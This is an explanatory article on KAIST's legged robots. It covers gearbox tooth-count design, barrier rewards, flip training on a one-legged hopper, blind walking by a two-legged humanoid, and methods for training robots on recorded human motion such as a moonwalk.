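ratio = 2 · P1 · (F − P1 + P2) / [(F − 2 · P1) · (P1 − P2)]

P1 and P2 are the numbers of teeth on the larger and smaller planet gears, and F is the number of teeth on the fixed ring. With the published numbers, the ratio is (2 · 44 · 120) / (44 · 12) = 10,560 / 528 = 20. *COMPAct* uses a different formula, which also gives 4 / 0.2 = 20.

The ratio depends heavily on the small difference between the planet gears. If the smaller one had 33 teeth instead of 32, and the output ring had 121 to match, the ratio would be 22. If the planet gears were equal, the output ring would not move.

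### Choosing the teeth

The tooth counts must be whole numbers that let the gears fit together. The fixed ring must have as many teeth as the sun plus twice the larger planet gear, which is 44 + 88 = 132. The output ring must have as many as the sun and both planet gears combined, which is 120. For evenly spaced planets to mesh, the sun's and fixed ring's combined 176 teeth must be divisible by the number of planets, which allows four planets but not three.

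The team also wanted the gearbox to sit inside the motor's rotor to keep the actuator thin. Each tooth adds 0.6 mm to a gear's diameter, and the space inside the rotor is 79.4 mm across, so the fixed ring can have at most 132 teeth.

Under these rules, with a 44-tooth sun and a ring of no more than 132 teeth, only the planet gears the team used give exactly 20:1. Choe and colleagues found them with mixed-integer nonlinear programming, an optimization method that allows whole-number variables and formulas like the one above. The laboratory had used this method for HOUND's gears in 2022.

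The program minimized a score that favored small planet gears, a small output ring and a fixed ring that fills the rotor. A gearbox three-quarters the size, with 33, 33, 24, 99 and 90 teeth, also gives 20:1 and beats the chosen design on the published score. The minimum gear sizes the team set to leave room for the shaft and bearings presumably excluded it. The gearbox they built has a sun gear 26.4 mm across, with a 12 mm hollow shaft for the wires.

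Efficiency was not part of the score, and it is the main weakness of this type of gearbox. *Prototype Design and Efficiency Analysis of a Novel Robot Drive* (2022) notes that compound planetary gearboxes lose significant power internally and are hard to make efficient at high ratios. The knee's tooth counts mean that while the output ring moves forward by a fifth of a turn, four-fifths of a turn's worth of its teeth roll past the planets, so the teeth there handle four times as much power as reaches the knee. If every contact between gears wasted 1% of the power passing through it, the gearbox would lose about 9%, compared with less than 2% for a simple planetary gearbox at 8:1.

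Other designers have accepted this drawback. *RAIPAL* (2026), a paper on a humanoid arm, reports 3K gearboxes with a ratio of 22:1 in the four upper-arm joints. Two ordinary planetary stages in a row can be more efficient, but the 3K design fits the whole reduction into a compact upper body. *Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications* (2026) gives more weight to efficiency. Its method lists the workable tooth combinations for each ratio up to 50:1 and keeps the most efficient one.

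The published peak torques for the knee and ankle actuators appear to have been calculated, not measured at the joint. The knee motor produces 0.32 newton-meters per ampere, so at 50 amperes and a 20:1 gear ratio the joint gets 0.32 × 50 × 20 = 320 newton-meters. For each ankle actuator, 0.44 × 50 × 8 gives 176. Both results match the published values exactly. The calculation ignores gear losses and the saturation of the motor's iron, which the team had measured and corrected for on HOUND. With a 9% gear loss, for example, the knee would reach about 290 newton-meters.

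### Rewards with permitted ranges

The hopper's controller came from HOUND with few changes. Part of its reward combines the usual points for matching the commanded speed with penalties for faults such as slipping. The penalties shrink the reward but can't make it negative, because the program multiplies the points by exp(0.2 × penalties), where the penalties sum to a negative number. If they total −5, the robot keeps 37% of its points.

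The other part is the barrier reward, which Kim and colleagues developed on HOUND. Engineers usually shape a gait by adding rewards and adjusting their weights until the robot moves well, and a small change in one weight can spoil the result. A barrier reward sets a permitted range for each quantity, such as a joint angle or the height of the body. The robot can move largely freely within these ranges, but its score falls steeply when it leaves them.

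For each limit, let z be the distance inside it, so that z is negative when the robot has gone past the limit. The score is

B(z) = log z, when z is greater than δ

B(z) = log δ − ½ · [((z − 2δ)/δ)² − 1], when z is δ or less

where δ is a small distance that sets how steep the penalty is. A plain logarithm drops to minus infinity at the limit and has no value beyond it. It would give no guidance early in training, when the simulated robot breaks nearly every limit. The second line replaces the logarithm with a parabola near the limit and beyond. The score keeps getting worse as the robot moves further out, so the training program can tell which way leads back.

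The hopper's knee, for example, has a permitted range of 0.11 to 2.09 radians and a δ of 0.08. The scores for its two limits add up to about 0 in the middle of the range, −3.3 at the lower limit, −5.8 at 0.08 radians below that limit and −9.3 at 0.16 radians below it.

The same method sets the rhythm of the hops. A sine wave determines when the robot's foot should be on the ground and when it should be in the air. The reward penalizes a mismatch between the foot and the wave sharply only when the wave is well away from zero. With the hopper's settings, the foot can spend roughly 40% to 60% of each cycle on the ground. The range was wider, at 30% to 70%, when HOUND walked on rough terrain.

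Choe and colleagues allowed the hopper a larger speed error than HOUND because they cared more about stable hopping than about exact speed. The hopper could miss its commanded speed by 0.6 m/s before reaching the barrier's limit, compared with 0.4 m/s for HOUND. The limits for standing still were stricter, and the center of mass had to stay within 4 cm of the middle of the foot from front to back and within 2 cm from side to side.

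During training, a second network, called the critic, predicts how much reward to expect. If the penalties are steep enough, the robot can learn to fall early, because a fall ends the simulated attempt and so avoids further penalties. To discourage this, Kim and colleagues used two critics, one for the barrier reward and one for the ordinary reward, which includes the penalty for falling. The program puts their results on the same scale before adding them, so the barrier reward can't outweigh everything else.

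Kim and colleagues trained ten policies with barrier rewards and ten with ordinary rewards only, then started each from 100 random states in simulation. The policies with barriers learned to walk in fewer rounds and reached the target position, while the others fell short. The difference was larger on high steps, where the robot with ordinary rewards got worse as training went on and finally stood still. The real HOUND robot climbed a 58 cm step in all five attempts, and its successor, HOUND2, climbed a 67 cm step in all five.

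It isn't clear how much of the improvement is due to the barriers. The ordinary version also had no preset gait, only a reward for how long the feet stayed in the air, so the rhythm signal may account for part of it. The method seems easy to adjust, though. When Kim and colleagues halved or doubled δ, HOUND followed its speed commands about as well as before.

### Simulating the ankle

The ankle was the hardest part of the hopper to simulate. Many simulators treat a robot as a tree, with only one path of joints between any two parts. The hopper's ankle has loops, because the foot connects to the calf through its own joint and also through the linkage from each motor. If one motor moves, the foot and the other motor's linkage have to move too.

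The team used RaiSim, a simulator that can handle such loops. It cuts each loop open to make a tree, then adds a constraint that holds the cut ends together. Each training attempt starts in a random pose, in which the ends usually don't meet. Before each attempt, the program therefore holds the ankle at its starting angles while the constraint pulls the other parts into place.

With this model, the policy could set target angles for the motors directly. A simpler simulation would have treated the ankle as two independent joints, each with its own motor, and misjudged how the motors share the load. That sharing mattered when the team tried a front flip.

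### Hopping, a step and a push

An operator steered the hopper with a joystick. Choe and colleagues commanded 0.8 m/s forward and then backward, and the robot hopped repeatedly in both directions, but they don't report the speed it reached. A robot moving at 0.3 m/s would still have been within the barrier's permitted range, although it would have earned fewer points for speed. The recorded joint torques and speeds repeat from hop to hop, which is better evidence of a steady rhythm than video alone.

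With the same controller, the robot hopped onto a platform about 85 mm high. It has no camera, so it had to respond to the early landing by feel. In another test, a person pushed the robot with their foot, and it started hopping and recovered its balance.

Choe and colleagues don't give the force of the push or the number of attempts at either test. The tests show that the robot could do these things, but not how often it would succeed.

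### Three ways to reward a flip

A front flip is harder for one leg than for a whole body because the leg has no arms to swing, so nearly all the rotation has to come from the push at takeoff. In *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe training the hopper to do one. They divided the two-second movement into 0.5 seconds for takeoff, 0.55 seconds in the air, and the rest for landing, and compared three rewards for the airborne phase.

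Earlier work on flips often rewarded the rotation speed of the robot's main body, which on the hopper is the thigh. Trained with this reward, the hopper never left the ground. It folded its knee and then quickly straightened it, which turned the thigh at 8.7 radians per second. The calf turned the other way, so the robot as a whole hardly turned.

Angular momentum is harder to fake because opposite rotations cancel out in the sum. It equals the robot's rotation rate times its inertia. The policy rewarded for angular momentum took off and rotated, but at no more than 4.8 radians per second. At that rate a full turn takes 1.3 seconds, more than twice the time set aside for the flight. The robot kept its leg stretched out. Folding it would have made the robot spin faster without changing its angular momentum, so it would not have increased the reward.

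The reward that worked was the rotation rate of the whole body:

rotation rate = angular momentum / inertia

Here, inertia means the inertia the robot would have if its joints were locked in their current positions. The robot can raise its rotation rate by pushing off harder or by folding its leg in the air, and the policy learned to do both. Before takeoff, it straightened the knee while pressing down through the heel, so the ground pushed up behind the center of mass and tipped the robot forward. The robot left the ground turning at 7.4 radians per second, then folded its knee and reached 10.6, a gain of 43%. Since its angular momentum could not change in the air, its inertia must have fallen by 30%.

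During the landing phase, a penalty for any remaining angular momentum replaced the rotation reward so that the robot would stop turning.

The policy rewarded for angular momentum reached 4.3 newton-meter-seconds, while the policy rewarded for rotation rate reached 6.0. Kang and colleagues call these values comparable, but a policy that had maximized its angular momentum should have had at least as much as the other one. Either the training got stuck on a poor solution or the other terms of the reward held it back. With this weaker push, the robot would have reached only about 7.6 radians per second even if it had folded its knee as tightly as the successful policy did. The advantage of the third reward therefore came partly from a better takeoff and not just from the fold in midair.

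### Motor limits at takeoff

The team trained the flip with the motor operating region it had first used on HOUND. This region lowers the available torque as a motor speeds up. It matters more for a flip than for hopping because the knee motor gets close to its limits both at takeoff, when the knee has to push hard while already straightening fast, and in the air, when it has to fold quickly.

To see how much the limits mattered, Kang and colleagues trained a second policy with fixed maximum torque and speed. It completed the flip in its training simulator. When they added the realistic limits to the simulation, this policy commanded torques that the motor couldn't deliver, and the hopper turned too slowly and landed before completing the rotation. The policy trained with the realistic limits completed the flip both in simulation and on the real hopper, where the rotation speed followed the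 simulated curve.

The team tested the second policy only in simulation, so this is weaker evidence than the treadmill test with HOUND, where both versions ran on hardware. But it isolates the cause better, because the policy's failed and successful simulations differed only in their motor limits.

To cover other errors, Kang and colleagues also varied the simulated robot's mass by up to 15%, its center of mass by up to 3 cm, and the stiffness and damping of its joint controllers by up to 10%. They varied friction in the knee from 0 to 0.7 newton-meters. The 3K gearbox might lose much more than that under a heavy load, since 9% of 300 newton-meters is 27. Varying the joint controllers may have covered part of this loss, because gear losses and a weaker controller both leave the joint with less torque than expected.

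The team penalized large contact forces and sudden changes in contact because a policy can learn to rely on one very large simulated push that lasts only an instant. A slight timing error is enough to make the real robot miss that push.

### The broken gear

That penalty did not protect the gears in the first hardware trials. The hopper completed one front flip, but the landing on its second attempt broke the sun gear in one of the ankle actuators. Popular Science reports that the robot landed cleanly after each somersault, but that can't include these early trials.

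This is because the ankle's loops allow the same ground force to load the two ankle motors very differently, depending on where it acts on the foot and how the linkages are positioned. Even a modest landing force can go mostly through one gearbox. Flat landings were especially unpredictable. If the foot was even slightly tilted, it skidded or twisted on impact, and the load on each motor varied widely between simulated landings.

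Kang and colleagues added a barrier reward that penalized the load itself when it left a permitted range. At each step, the simulation calculated this load, the torque that the ground put on each joint, from the contact forces and the geometry of the leg. Because an impact is so short, the reward for a good flip might still outweigh the penalty. So when the load passed a critical level, the program also ended the attempt, as a broken gear would, with a probability of 50%. Ending every such attempt would have stopped the robot from exploring early in training, when it landed badly most of the time.

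With the new policy, the hopper landed on one particular corner of its foot and then rolled the foot flat, which spread the impact over a longer time. In simulation, the average load was about the same as before, but the highest loads were lower and varied less. On the real robot, the peak torque at the ankle's sun gear fell from about 21 to 17 newton-meters and came later in the landing. The hopper then completed eight trials without breaking anything.

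One break in two trials against none in eight is thin evidence. The first gear may have had a flaw, and eight trials could easily pass without a break even if one landing in ten broke a gear. The drop in peak torque is more convincing because it fits the change in how the foot lands, but these torques are estimates. The team had no sensor on the gear, so it calculated the load from the motor's torque and the joint's measured acceleration.

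The estimates also don't explain why the gear broke. At 50 amperes, the ankle motor produces 0.44 × 50 = 22 newton-meters, slightly more than the estimated peak load of 21 newton-meters in the landings without the penalty, so a gear that couldn't survive that load would be too weak for its own motor. More likely, the impact included a spike too short for the measurements to catch, or earlier landings had already weakened the teeth. If the teeth were already weakened, eight trials are too few to show that the gentler landing solved the problem.

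## Two legs in the laboratory, September 2025

On 19 September 2025 KAIST announced the hopper's successor, a pair of legs with hips and a waist but no arms or upper body. Asia Business Daily reported that it had a top speed of 3.25 m/s on flat ground, 3.6 times that of HUBO2, and could handle height differences of more than 30 cm. The team made all the main parts itself. Its next targets were a speed of 4.0 m/s, height differences of more than 40 cm and climbing a ladder.

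KAIST described the robot as 165 cm tall and 75 kg, but a bare lower body could hardly be that tall or heavy. The figures match the man on whom Choe and colleagues modeled the hopper's leg, and his legs reach only about 86 cm from sole to hip. Two legs like the hopper's weigh 25 kg, so the hips, waist, electronics and battery would have to add another 50 kg. The figures more likely describe the complete robot the team was working toward, unless the legs carried ballast.

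The September robot had almost nothing above the waist. This made it lighter, so each step needed less torque, and its good running in the early tests doesn't show that the knees are strong enough for a full body. It also made running harder in one way, because a runner's arms and trunk help to cancel the twist caused by the swinging legs.

### On the treadmill

The evidence for the speed is a two-minute video, which tech360.tv's *KAIST Humanoid Robot Showcases Advanced Mobility, Moonwalk* describes. The robot walks on a treadmill at 0.98 m/s, then runs at 2.6 m/s and finally at 3.3 m/s, which is probably the announced 3.25 m/s, rounded. Popular Science's *Do humanoids dream of becoming human* gives a higher speed of 12.6 km/h, or 3.5 m/s, but does not describe the test behind it.

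A treadmill measures running speed fairly well, because a robot that runs slower than the belt soon drifts off the back. It doesn't test starting, stopping or turning. KAIST hasn't published how long the robot kept up each speed. With HOUND, the team counted a speed only after the robot had held it for 10 seconds.

Cables hang from above the robot as it runs, and the caption on tech360.tv describes them as supporting it. Slack cables would do little except catch a fall, but taut ones would carry part of the robot's weight and keep it from tipping over. The cables may also have supplied power or commands, as the hopper's cable did. So the video is better evidence that the legs could move fast enough than that the robot could balance on its own at that speed.

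The target of 4.0 m/s is 23% faster. If the robot takes steps of the same length more often, the torque needed to swing each leg back and forth rises with the square of the step rate, by about 51%. The motors also have less torque available because they are turning faster. Longer steps would ease this, but the robot would have to spend more time in the air or swing its legs wider.

The 30 cm figure is harder to interpret. KAIST presented it as a measure of how well the robot handles steps, stairs and obstacles but gave no details of the test, so the robot may have stepped up, stepped down or jumped. For comparison, a stair in a house is usually less than 20 cm high.

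The angles below are rough estimates of how far the front knee would have to bend to step up, given a thigh of 38.3 cm and a calf of 41 cm. They assume that the back leg is straight, the front foot is on the step, and the hip is directly above the front ankle.

| Height of step | Bend of the front knee | Torque to hold 75 kg on that leg |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 103° | about 230 newton-meters |
| 40 cm | 121° | about 250 newton-meters |

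The hopper's knee can bend 130 degrees and has a calculated peak torque of 320 newton-meters. If the humanoid has the same knee, a 40 cm step is possible, but the knee would have to bend close to its limit and just past the 120 degrees at which the hopper's reward began to heavily penalize bending. The robot could make the step easier by rising onto its toes or leaning forward.

### The papers behind the announcement

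KAIST had promised results on the two-legged robot at the Humanoids 2025 conference, but the team's paper there was the one on the hopper's design. tech360.tv also listed a presentation on 29 September at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL 2025). According to the KAIST Dynamic Robot Control & Design Laboratory's *Publications*, the team's paper there was the one by Kang and colleagues on the hopper's front flip.

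Neither paper contains a test of the two-legged robot. The design paper includes a concept drawing of the robot, the number of its joints and the size of the man it was modeled on. The flip paper deals only with the hopper.

The confusion probably began with an announcement that covered both machines. Inspenet's *Next-generation humanoid robot developed for extreme environments* describes the hopper as parallel work in the same project and names JongHun Choe, Dongyun Kang and Gijeong Kim, the three researchers who contributed equally to the flip paper. South Korea's Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy funded the project. Choe and colleagues thank the same ministry for funding the hopper through a program for industrial humanoids, so for the funders a hopper paper was a result of the humanoid project.

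The laboratory's list of papers runs to July 2026 and still includes none on the humanoid. On its *Robots* page, the laboratory describes the machine as a full-size humanoid for dynamic locomotion with custom actuators, but gives no specifications. So there is no published count of falls, record of joint torques, or comparison of the robot with its simulation. The team had published at least some of these for both HOUND and the hopper.

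### Walking without cameras

Elsewhere in the video, people kick and shove the robot, and it steadies itself and goes back to walking. It also crosses scattered debris and goes up and down steps without cameras. KAIST (2025) wrote in its newsletter that the robot keeps its balance "with its eyes closed". Engineers call this blind walking because the robot relies only on proprioception, the sense of its own body.

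KAIST has published the details of this method only for the hopper, so it is an inference that the humanoid uses it too. There is good reason to think it does, because the same people built both robots and the hopper's controller extended one that had run HOUND on its hind legs. In that mode HOUND could also climb stairs and carry a 7.5 kg object, again without cameras, according to the KAIST Dynamic Robot Control & Design Laboratory. But when Choe and colleagues list what the two-legged robot will take from the hopper, they mention the electrical layout and the gearbox design method, not the controller.

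The hopper has sensors for its joint angles and an inertial sensor that measures rotation and acceleration. None of them measures how fast the body is moving over the ground, which is one of the things a controller most needs to know. After a shove, a robot has to step in the direction it is falling. In a simple model that treats the body as a weight on a stick, the foot must land this far beyond the center of mass to bring it to a stop:

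distance = v · √(h / g)

where v is the body's speed, h the height of its center of mass and g the acceleration of gravity. With the center of mass at 0.8 m, a robot drifting at 0.5 m/s has to step 14 cm beyond it. If it misjudges its speed by 0.1 m/s, the foot lands 3 cm off. A foot 20 cm long can make up for that, but not for an error several times as large.

Adding up the measured acceleration over time gives an estimate of speed, but the errors add up too. If the robot's tilt estimate is off by one degree, part of gravity looks like a forward acceleration of 0.17 m/s², and after five seconds the speed estimate is off by almost 0.9 m/s.

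The robot's speed can also be estimated from its legs. While a foot is planted, the hip moves over it at a speed equal to the leg's length times its rate of rotation. An 86 cm leg turning at 1.1 radians per second carries the hip forward at about 0.95 m/s. This method works only if the robot knows which foot is on the ground and that foot isn't slipping, so it can't be used during the flight phase of running, when both feet are in the air.

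Choe and colleagues used a second neural network, the estimator, for this problem. From a short history of sensor readings, it estimates the body's speed, whether the foot is touching the ground, and the height of the terrain around the foot, none of which the hopper can measure directly. It also estimates the angles and speeds of the ankle, which engineers could calculate from the motors' positions, but only with extra geometry on the real robot. The policy receives these estimates along with the sensor readings.

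A history of readings helps because a single reading is ambiguous. The body's horizontal speed hardly changes in the air, so the last moments on the ground are a good guide to it. A history also helps reveal contact, because a leg follows its target angles closely while swinging freely but lags behind them once it meets the ground. The hopper's flip policy also received its own recent commands, so it had the information needed to detect this lag. Low gear friction makes the lag easier to interpret, since a stiff gearbox can make a joint lag even when nothing is touching the foot.

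The team trains the estimator and the policy together. The simulator provides the true speed, contact and terrain, so the program can correct the estimator by comparing each estimate with the true value. Meanwhile, the policy learns to act on estimates that are somewhat wrong, as they will be on the real robot. Choe and colleagues took this approach from earlier work that Jemin Hwangbo co-wrote.

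The critic, the network that predicts how much reward to expect, receives the true values instead of the guesses. Suppose two simulated robots have identical sensor readings, but one is about to catch its foot on a step. A critic given only those readings would predict the same reward for both. When one robot stumbled, the program would attribute the stumble partly to its last action, even though that action may have been good. A critic that also receives information about the step predicts the low reward, so the program evaluates the action more accurately.

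This saves training time, and because the critic is used only during training, the real robot never needs information it can't have. Engineers call such a critic "privileged". Only the policy and the estimator go onto the robot.

### What a blind robot can't avoid

The estimator calculates its terrain estimate from what the feet have already touched. If a foot lands while its leg is still bent, the ground there is higher than expected, and after two or three stairs it is reasonable to expect another. A blind robot can therefore climb stairs by lifting its feet high on every step and reacting when one hits something.

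The estimator can at best predict an average of the possible terrain ahead of the feet. For example, among simulated worlds with the same sensor history, the floor might stay level in half and drop by 20 cm in the other half. If training minimizes squared error, as is usual, the best estimate is a 10 cm drop, which is wrong in both cases.

A blind robot can't avoid a gap it hasn't touched. It detects the gap only when its foot fails to meet the ground, and by then its body is already moving onto that foot. A body in free fall takes 0.14 seconds to drop 10 cm, and at 3.25 m/s the robot travels 46 cm in that time. It may still recover from a shallow hole, but a wide or deep one leaves nothing to push against. It also can't choose a path around the debris, or stop before the edge of a platform unless an operator stops it.

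KAIST's work with four-legged robots suggests what vision adds. *Professor Hyun Myung's research team develops DreamWaQ++*, from KAIST, describes a robot that stops at an uncertain drop to inspect the ground before moving on, and picks more efficient routes past obstacles. Myung's group also handles the humanoid's navigation. In July 2026, KAIST reported that Park's four-legged robot could leap over gaps.

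In September 2025, Park's team set three targets for the robot, which were speed on flat ground, a high step and climbing a ladder. It doesn't need cameras for the first and may not need them for the second. To climb a ladder, it would need arms and would have to know where the rungs are before reaching for them.

### Deep knees, straight legs and a moonwalk

In the rest of the video, the robot moves in unusual ways. It duck-walks forward with its knees deeply bent and, in another sequence, bounds on stiff legs, as athletes do in training. It also moonwalks on a moving belt at the start of the video and again, for longer, at the end.

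The duck walk and the bounds test different parts of the leg. A deep crouch puts a steady load on the knees. A 75 kg robot standing on one leg, with its knee bent as far as in the calculation for the 30 cm step, needs about twice the knee torque that it needs in the gentler crouch with the knee 15 cm forward. The knee motor also gives off more than four times as much heat. With straight legs, the knees can hardly push, so the ankles provide most of the push to leave the ground.

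KAIST hasn't published how it trained these movements, or whether one policy performs them all. The barrier rewards the team used on HOUND and the hopper could produce at least two of them. Limiting the body's height to a low range would produce something like a duck walk, and limiting the knee angles to a narrow range near zero would keep the legs straight.

The moonwalk fits this method less easily because it depends on a particular sequence of foot positions, which a few permitted ranges don't describe. It also requires the foot to slide along the ground, which the hopper's reward penalized.

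## Training a robot on recorded human movement

A command to a walking robot usually consists of three numbers: forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. In *Push the Limit*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) give such commands to a humanoid with 17 joints. Many gaits would follow the same command equally well, and training settles on one that scores well in the simulator, whether or not it looks sensible. Huang and colleagues note that existing two-legged sprinters flail their arms and hold their torsos rigidly upright. A reward for speed doesn't depend on the arms, and flailing them takes little torque. It may even help by canceling some of the twist from the legs.

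Engineers can fix an odd gait by adding a term to the reward, as Park's team did to make HOUND trot. But someone has to notice each fault and find a formula that removes it. That is manageable for a trot, but a dance would need a very long list of formulas. *Expressive Whole-Body Control* (2024) argues more generally that speed, heading and gait pattern leave out much of how people move.

A recording of a person gives the robot a target for its whole body at every moment, so nobody has to write a formula for how the arms should move. But people run with muscles and tendons, and their way of running isn't necessarily the fastest or most efficient for a machine with motors. Park told Popular Science that he prefers to take ideas from nature rather than replicate it directly.

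### From a person to a robot

The first step is to record the movement. In motion capture, several cameras track markers on a person's body, and a computer reconstructs the positions of the joints. Ordinary video is cheaper and far more plentiful, but software has to estimate depth from flat images. CMU Robotics Institute's *New Framework From CMU, NVIDIA Enables Stiff Humanoids To Move With Agility* describes ASAP, a 2025 training method that starts from video.

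Next comes retargeting, which converts the recording into a movement that fits the robot's body. Frey and colleagues describe it as an optimization problem. For each frame, a program works backward from where the body parts should be to the joint angles that put them there. In a simple version, it looks for the angles q that minimize

Σ w_i · |p_i(q) − s · h_i|²

where h_i is the position of a point on the person, such as an ankle or a hand, and p_i(q) is the position of the matching point on the robot. The factor s scales the person to the robot's size, and the weights w_i set how much each point matters. Similar terms match the orientation of the feet and hands, and the robot's joint limits restrict the search. Frey and colleagues note that retargeting in advance gives more realistic results than retargeting live, when the computer has little time for each frame.

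For a robot with 86 cm legs and a person with 95 cm legs, the scale factor s is about 0.9. Without scaling, a robot with its hips at the person's hip height would have its feet 9 cm above the floor.

Retargeting fits a movement to the robot's proportions, but the result can still be physically impossible. Suppose a person jumps 20 cm high, which takes 0.40 seconds from takeoff to landing. Scaled to the robot, the jump is 18 cm high but still lasts 0.40 seconds, as if gravity were 10% weaker. A real robot jumping that high would land after 0.38 seconds. Joint speeds can cause a bigger mismatch. If the person's knee straightens at 20 radians per second, the retargeted motion requires the same speed, but the knee KAIST built in 2025 can turn at only about 10 radians per second.

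A recording also contains no forces. It shows the angle of the knee and the position of each foot, but not the torque in the knee or the weight on the foot. The third step, training in simulation, has to supply the missing forces. The policy learns by trial and error which joint commands bring the simulated robot as close to the recording as its body and motors allow. If the simulation includes the motor operating region, and the recorded knee moves too fast for the real motor, the policy follows the movement only as far as that motor could.

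The last step is to run the trained policy on the real robot. Hyundai Motor and Boston Dynamics also used motion capture and then reinforcement learning to train the humanoid Atlas on soccer moves, according to Asia Business Daily's *Atlas Robot Masters the 'Ghost Rabona Kick'... Hyundai Motor Unveils Behind-the-Scenes Training*.

### Motion tracking

The most direct way to use a recording is to compare the robot's pose with the recorded pose at the same moment, and to lower the reward as the distance grows. This is motion tracking. A typical formula is

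pose reward = exp(−k · Σ (q_i − r_i)²)

where q_i is the angle of joint i on the robot, r_i is its angle in the retargeted recording, and k sets how quickly the reward falls. With k = 2, a robot whose 12 leg joints are each off by 0.1 radian, or about 6 degrees, earns 0.79 of a possible 1. If they are each off by 0.3 radian, it earns 0.12. Engineers usually add similar terms for the joint speeds, the positions of the hands and feet, and the path of the body.

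The exponential reward changes little when the robot is far from the recorded movement. Reducing the error from 0.6 to 0.5 radian per joint raises the reward only from 0.0002 to 0.0025. Huang and colleagues had the same problem with an exponential reward for running direction, so they added a second term that decreases linearly. *MuGen* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) omits the exponential and minimizes a weighted sum of the absolute differences.

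Starting simulated attempts at random points in the recording also helps, because the simulated figure can practice the landing of a flip before it has learned the takeoff. *PressMimic* (2026) credits this technique to DeepMimic, the 2018 project that established motion tracking with reinforcement learning, using animated figures in a physics simulator. Huang and colleagues use it for 20% of their attempts so that the policy practices full-speed running from the start.

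Later projects extended tracking to many movements at once and then to real robots. *Expressive Whole-Body Control* used reinforcement learning and a large collection of motion-capture recordings to train a controller, then ran it on a human-sized robot. ASAP added a second stage of training to correct for differences between the simulated robot and the real one. By October 2025 the main techniques were common enough that Peng (2025) released them together as open-source code in *MimicKit*.

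Tracking suits movements that have to happen in a particular order, like a dance or a kick, but the policy needs a reference for every moment. Feng and colleagues point out that a program that generates new references may produce movements the robot can't follow. In one of their simulations, a policy trained on about an hour of walking, running and similar movement kept its balance when given an unfamiliar dance to track, but couldn't perform it well. A new policy trained on a single clip of dancing performed that dance accurately. The group also showed short stretches of ordinary and crouched walking on a real Unitree G1.

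### Adversarial motion priors

The other main method, adversarial motion priors (AMP), dates from 2021. It trains a second neural network, called the discriminator, on short snippets of movement from both the recordings and the simulated robot. The discriminator learns to give the recorded snippets higher scores, and the policy earns style points when its own snippets score well. The robot is never compared with a particular frame. As its movement improves, the discriminator has to pick up subtler differences, and the policy has to remove those too.

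The robot can draw on any part of any recording at any time. If someone pushes it, it can shorten a step without losing points for falling behind the recording. Nobody has to choose a clip for each situation either. An ordinary reward tells the robot what to do, and the discriminator affects how it does it. Huang and colleagues add the two like this:

reward = 0.8 · (task + regularization) + 0.2 · style

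The task part covers speed and direction, and the regularization part penalizes things like high torque and abrupt commands. The style part is proportional to

exp(tanh(α · D)) − 1/e

where D is the discriminator's score and α is a constant. The function tanh squeezes any score into the range from −1 to 1, so the expression runs from 0 for the least human-like movement to about 2.35 for the most. Huang and colleagues kept it from going negative so that the robot wouldn't learn to fall early to avoid losing points, a problem that Kim and colleagues had also faced with HOUND's barrier rewards.

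A single discriminator can also reward the wrong skill. Huang and colleagues had recordings of standing, turning in place, walking and running. With one discriminator for all four, a snippet scored well if it resembled any of them, so the simulated robot earned style points for standing almost still when told to turn. They solved this by giving each skill its own discriminator, and used the controller on a sprinting robot from Noetix Robotics. According to their paper, earlier AMP controllers had produced convincingly human movement only at moderate speeds.

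Researchers using this method still have to design the task reward. *Learning Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026) criticizes recent soccer controllers for depending on hand-made rewards even though they use AMP. A soccer robot has to learn to walk, kick and recover from the kick, and the rewards for these can conflict.

Both methods need example movements, but these can be computed instead of recorded. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) computed them for HOUND in *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, noting that recording animals on varied terrain is difficult and costly. Their optimization program treated the robot as a single rigid body moving in a vertical plane. In 8 minutes, it produced 180,000 short movements totaling 15.5 hours, along with the torques needed to produce each one, which a recording lacks.

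The team could therefore train a network to produce torques by copying, without trial and error. Reinforcement learning then chose among the movements and added corrections. With the finished controller, HOUND covered 1.1 km of campus paths and 0.34 km of forest trail, trotting or bounding as needed. Calculation works well for gaits because engineers can describe a good trot with a few physical rules. It is much harder to write down what makes a dance look right, so recordings are an easier source for dance movements.

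### How a moonwalk works

A moonwalking dancer appears to walk forward while traveling backward. One foot stays in place on its toes while the other slides back past it, flat on the floor. Then the feet switch.

The sliding foot has to carry little weight. KAIST hasn't published the loads on the robot's feet, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Take a 75 kg robot, which weighs 736 newtons, with a tenth of its weight on the sliding foot and a friction coefficient of 0.6 under both feet:

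drag on the sliding foot = 0.6 × 0.1 × 736 ≈ 44 newtons

maximum grip of the planted foot = 0.6 × 0.9 × 736 ≈ 400 newtons

The planted foot easily resists the sliding foot's drag and has plenty of grip left to push the body backward. As more weight moves to the sliding foot, its drag rises and the planted foot's grip falls. The two are equal when each foot carries half the weight. If the sliding foot carries more than half, the planted foot slips instead.

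The robot's mass and the friction coefficient don't affect this halfway point, so a robot that keeps most of its weight off the sliding foot could moonwalk on rough or smooth floors, provided both soles grip equally well. Friction does affect how hard the motors work. Dragging a foot against 44 newtons of friction at the end of an 86 cm leg takes about 38 newton-meters of torque at the hip. With half the robot's weight on that foot, it would take about 190.

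The hard part is swapping the planted and sliding feet. The zero-moment point lies between the feet, closer to the one that carries more weight. If the feet are 40 cm apart and the sliding one carries a tenth of the weight, the point is 4 cm from the planted foot. During the swap, it has to move 32 cm, to within 4 cm of the other foot. Partway through, the feet carry nearly equal weight and neither can slide freely, so a slow shift would cause a visible hitch in the glide.

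A recording doesn't show this weight shift directly, because two nearly identical poses can distribute weight very differently between the feet. *PressMimic* criticizes existing tracking methods for rewarding only positions and orientations and ignoring the forces between the feet and the ground, which often makes the feet slide. Sliding is usually a fault, but a moonwalk requires one foot to slide while the other stays planted, so the slipping penalty KAIST used on the hopper would have to apply only to the planted foot.

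The reward has to depend on how the body or feet move over the floor, as well as on the joint angles. If it depended only on the joint angles, a robot with equal weight on both feet could slide them back and forth in opposite directions, match every recorded angle, and go nowhere. With the added term, a simulated robot that puts too much weight on the sliding foot falls behind the recording and loses points. The policy can then find the right weight shift by trial and error, even though the recording doesn't contain it.

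AMP is less suited to the moonwalk. If the recordings include ordinary backward walking, the robot could walk backward that way and still earn the style reward. Even if the recordings showed only moonwalking, the discriminator would score short snippets, so it wouldn't make the robot follow a routine from beginning to end.

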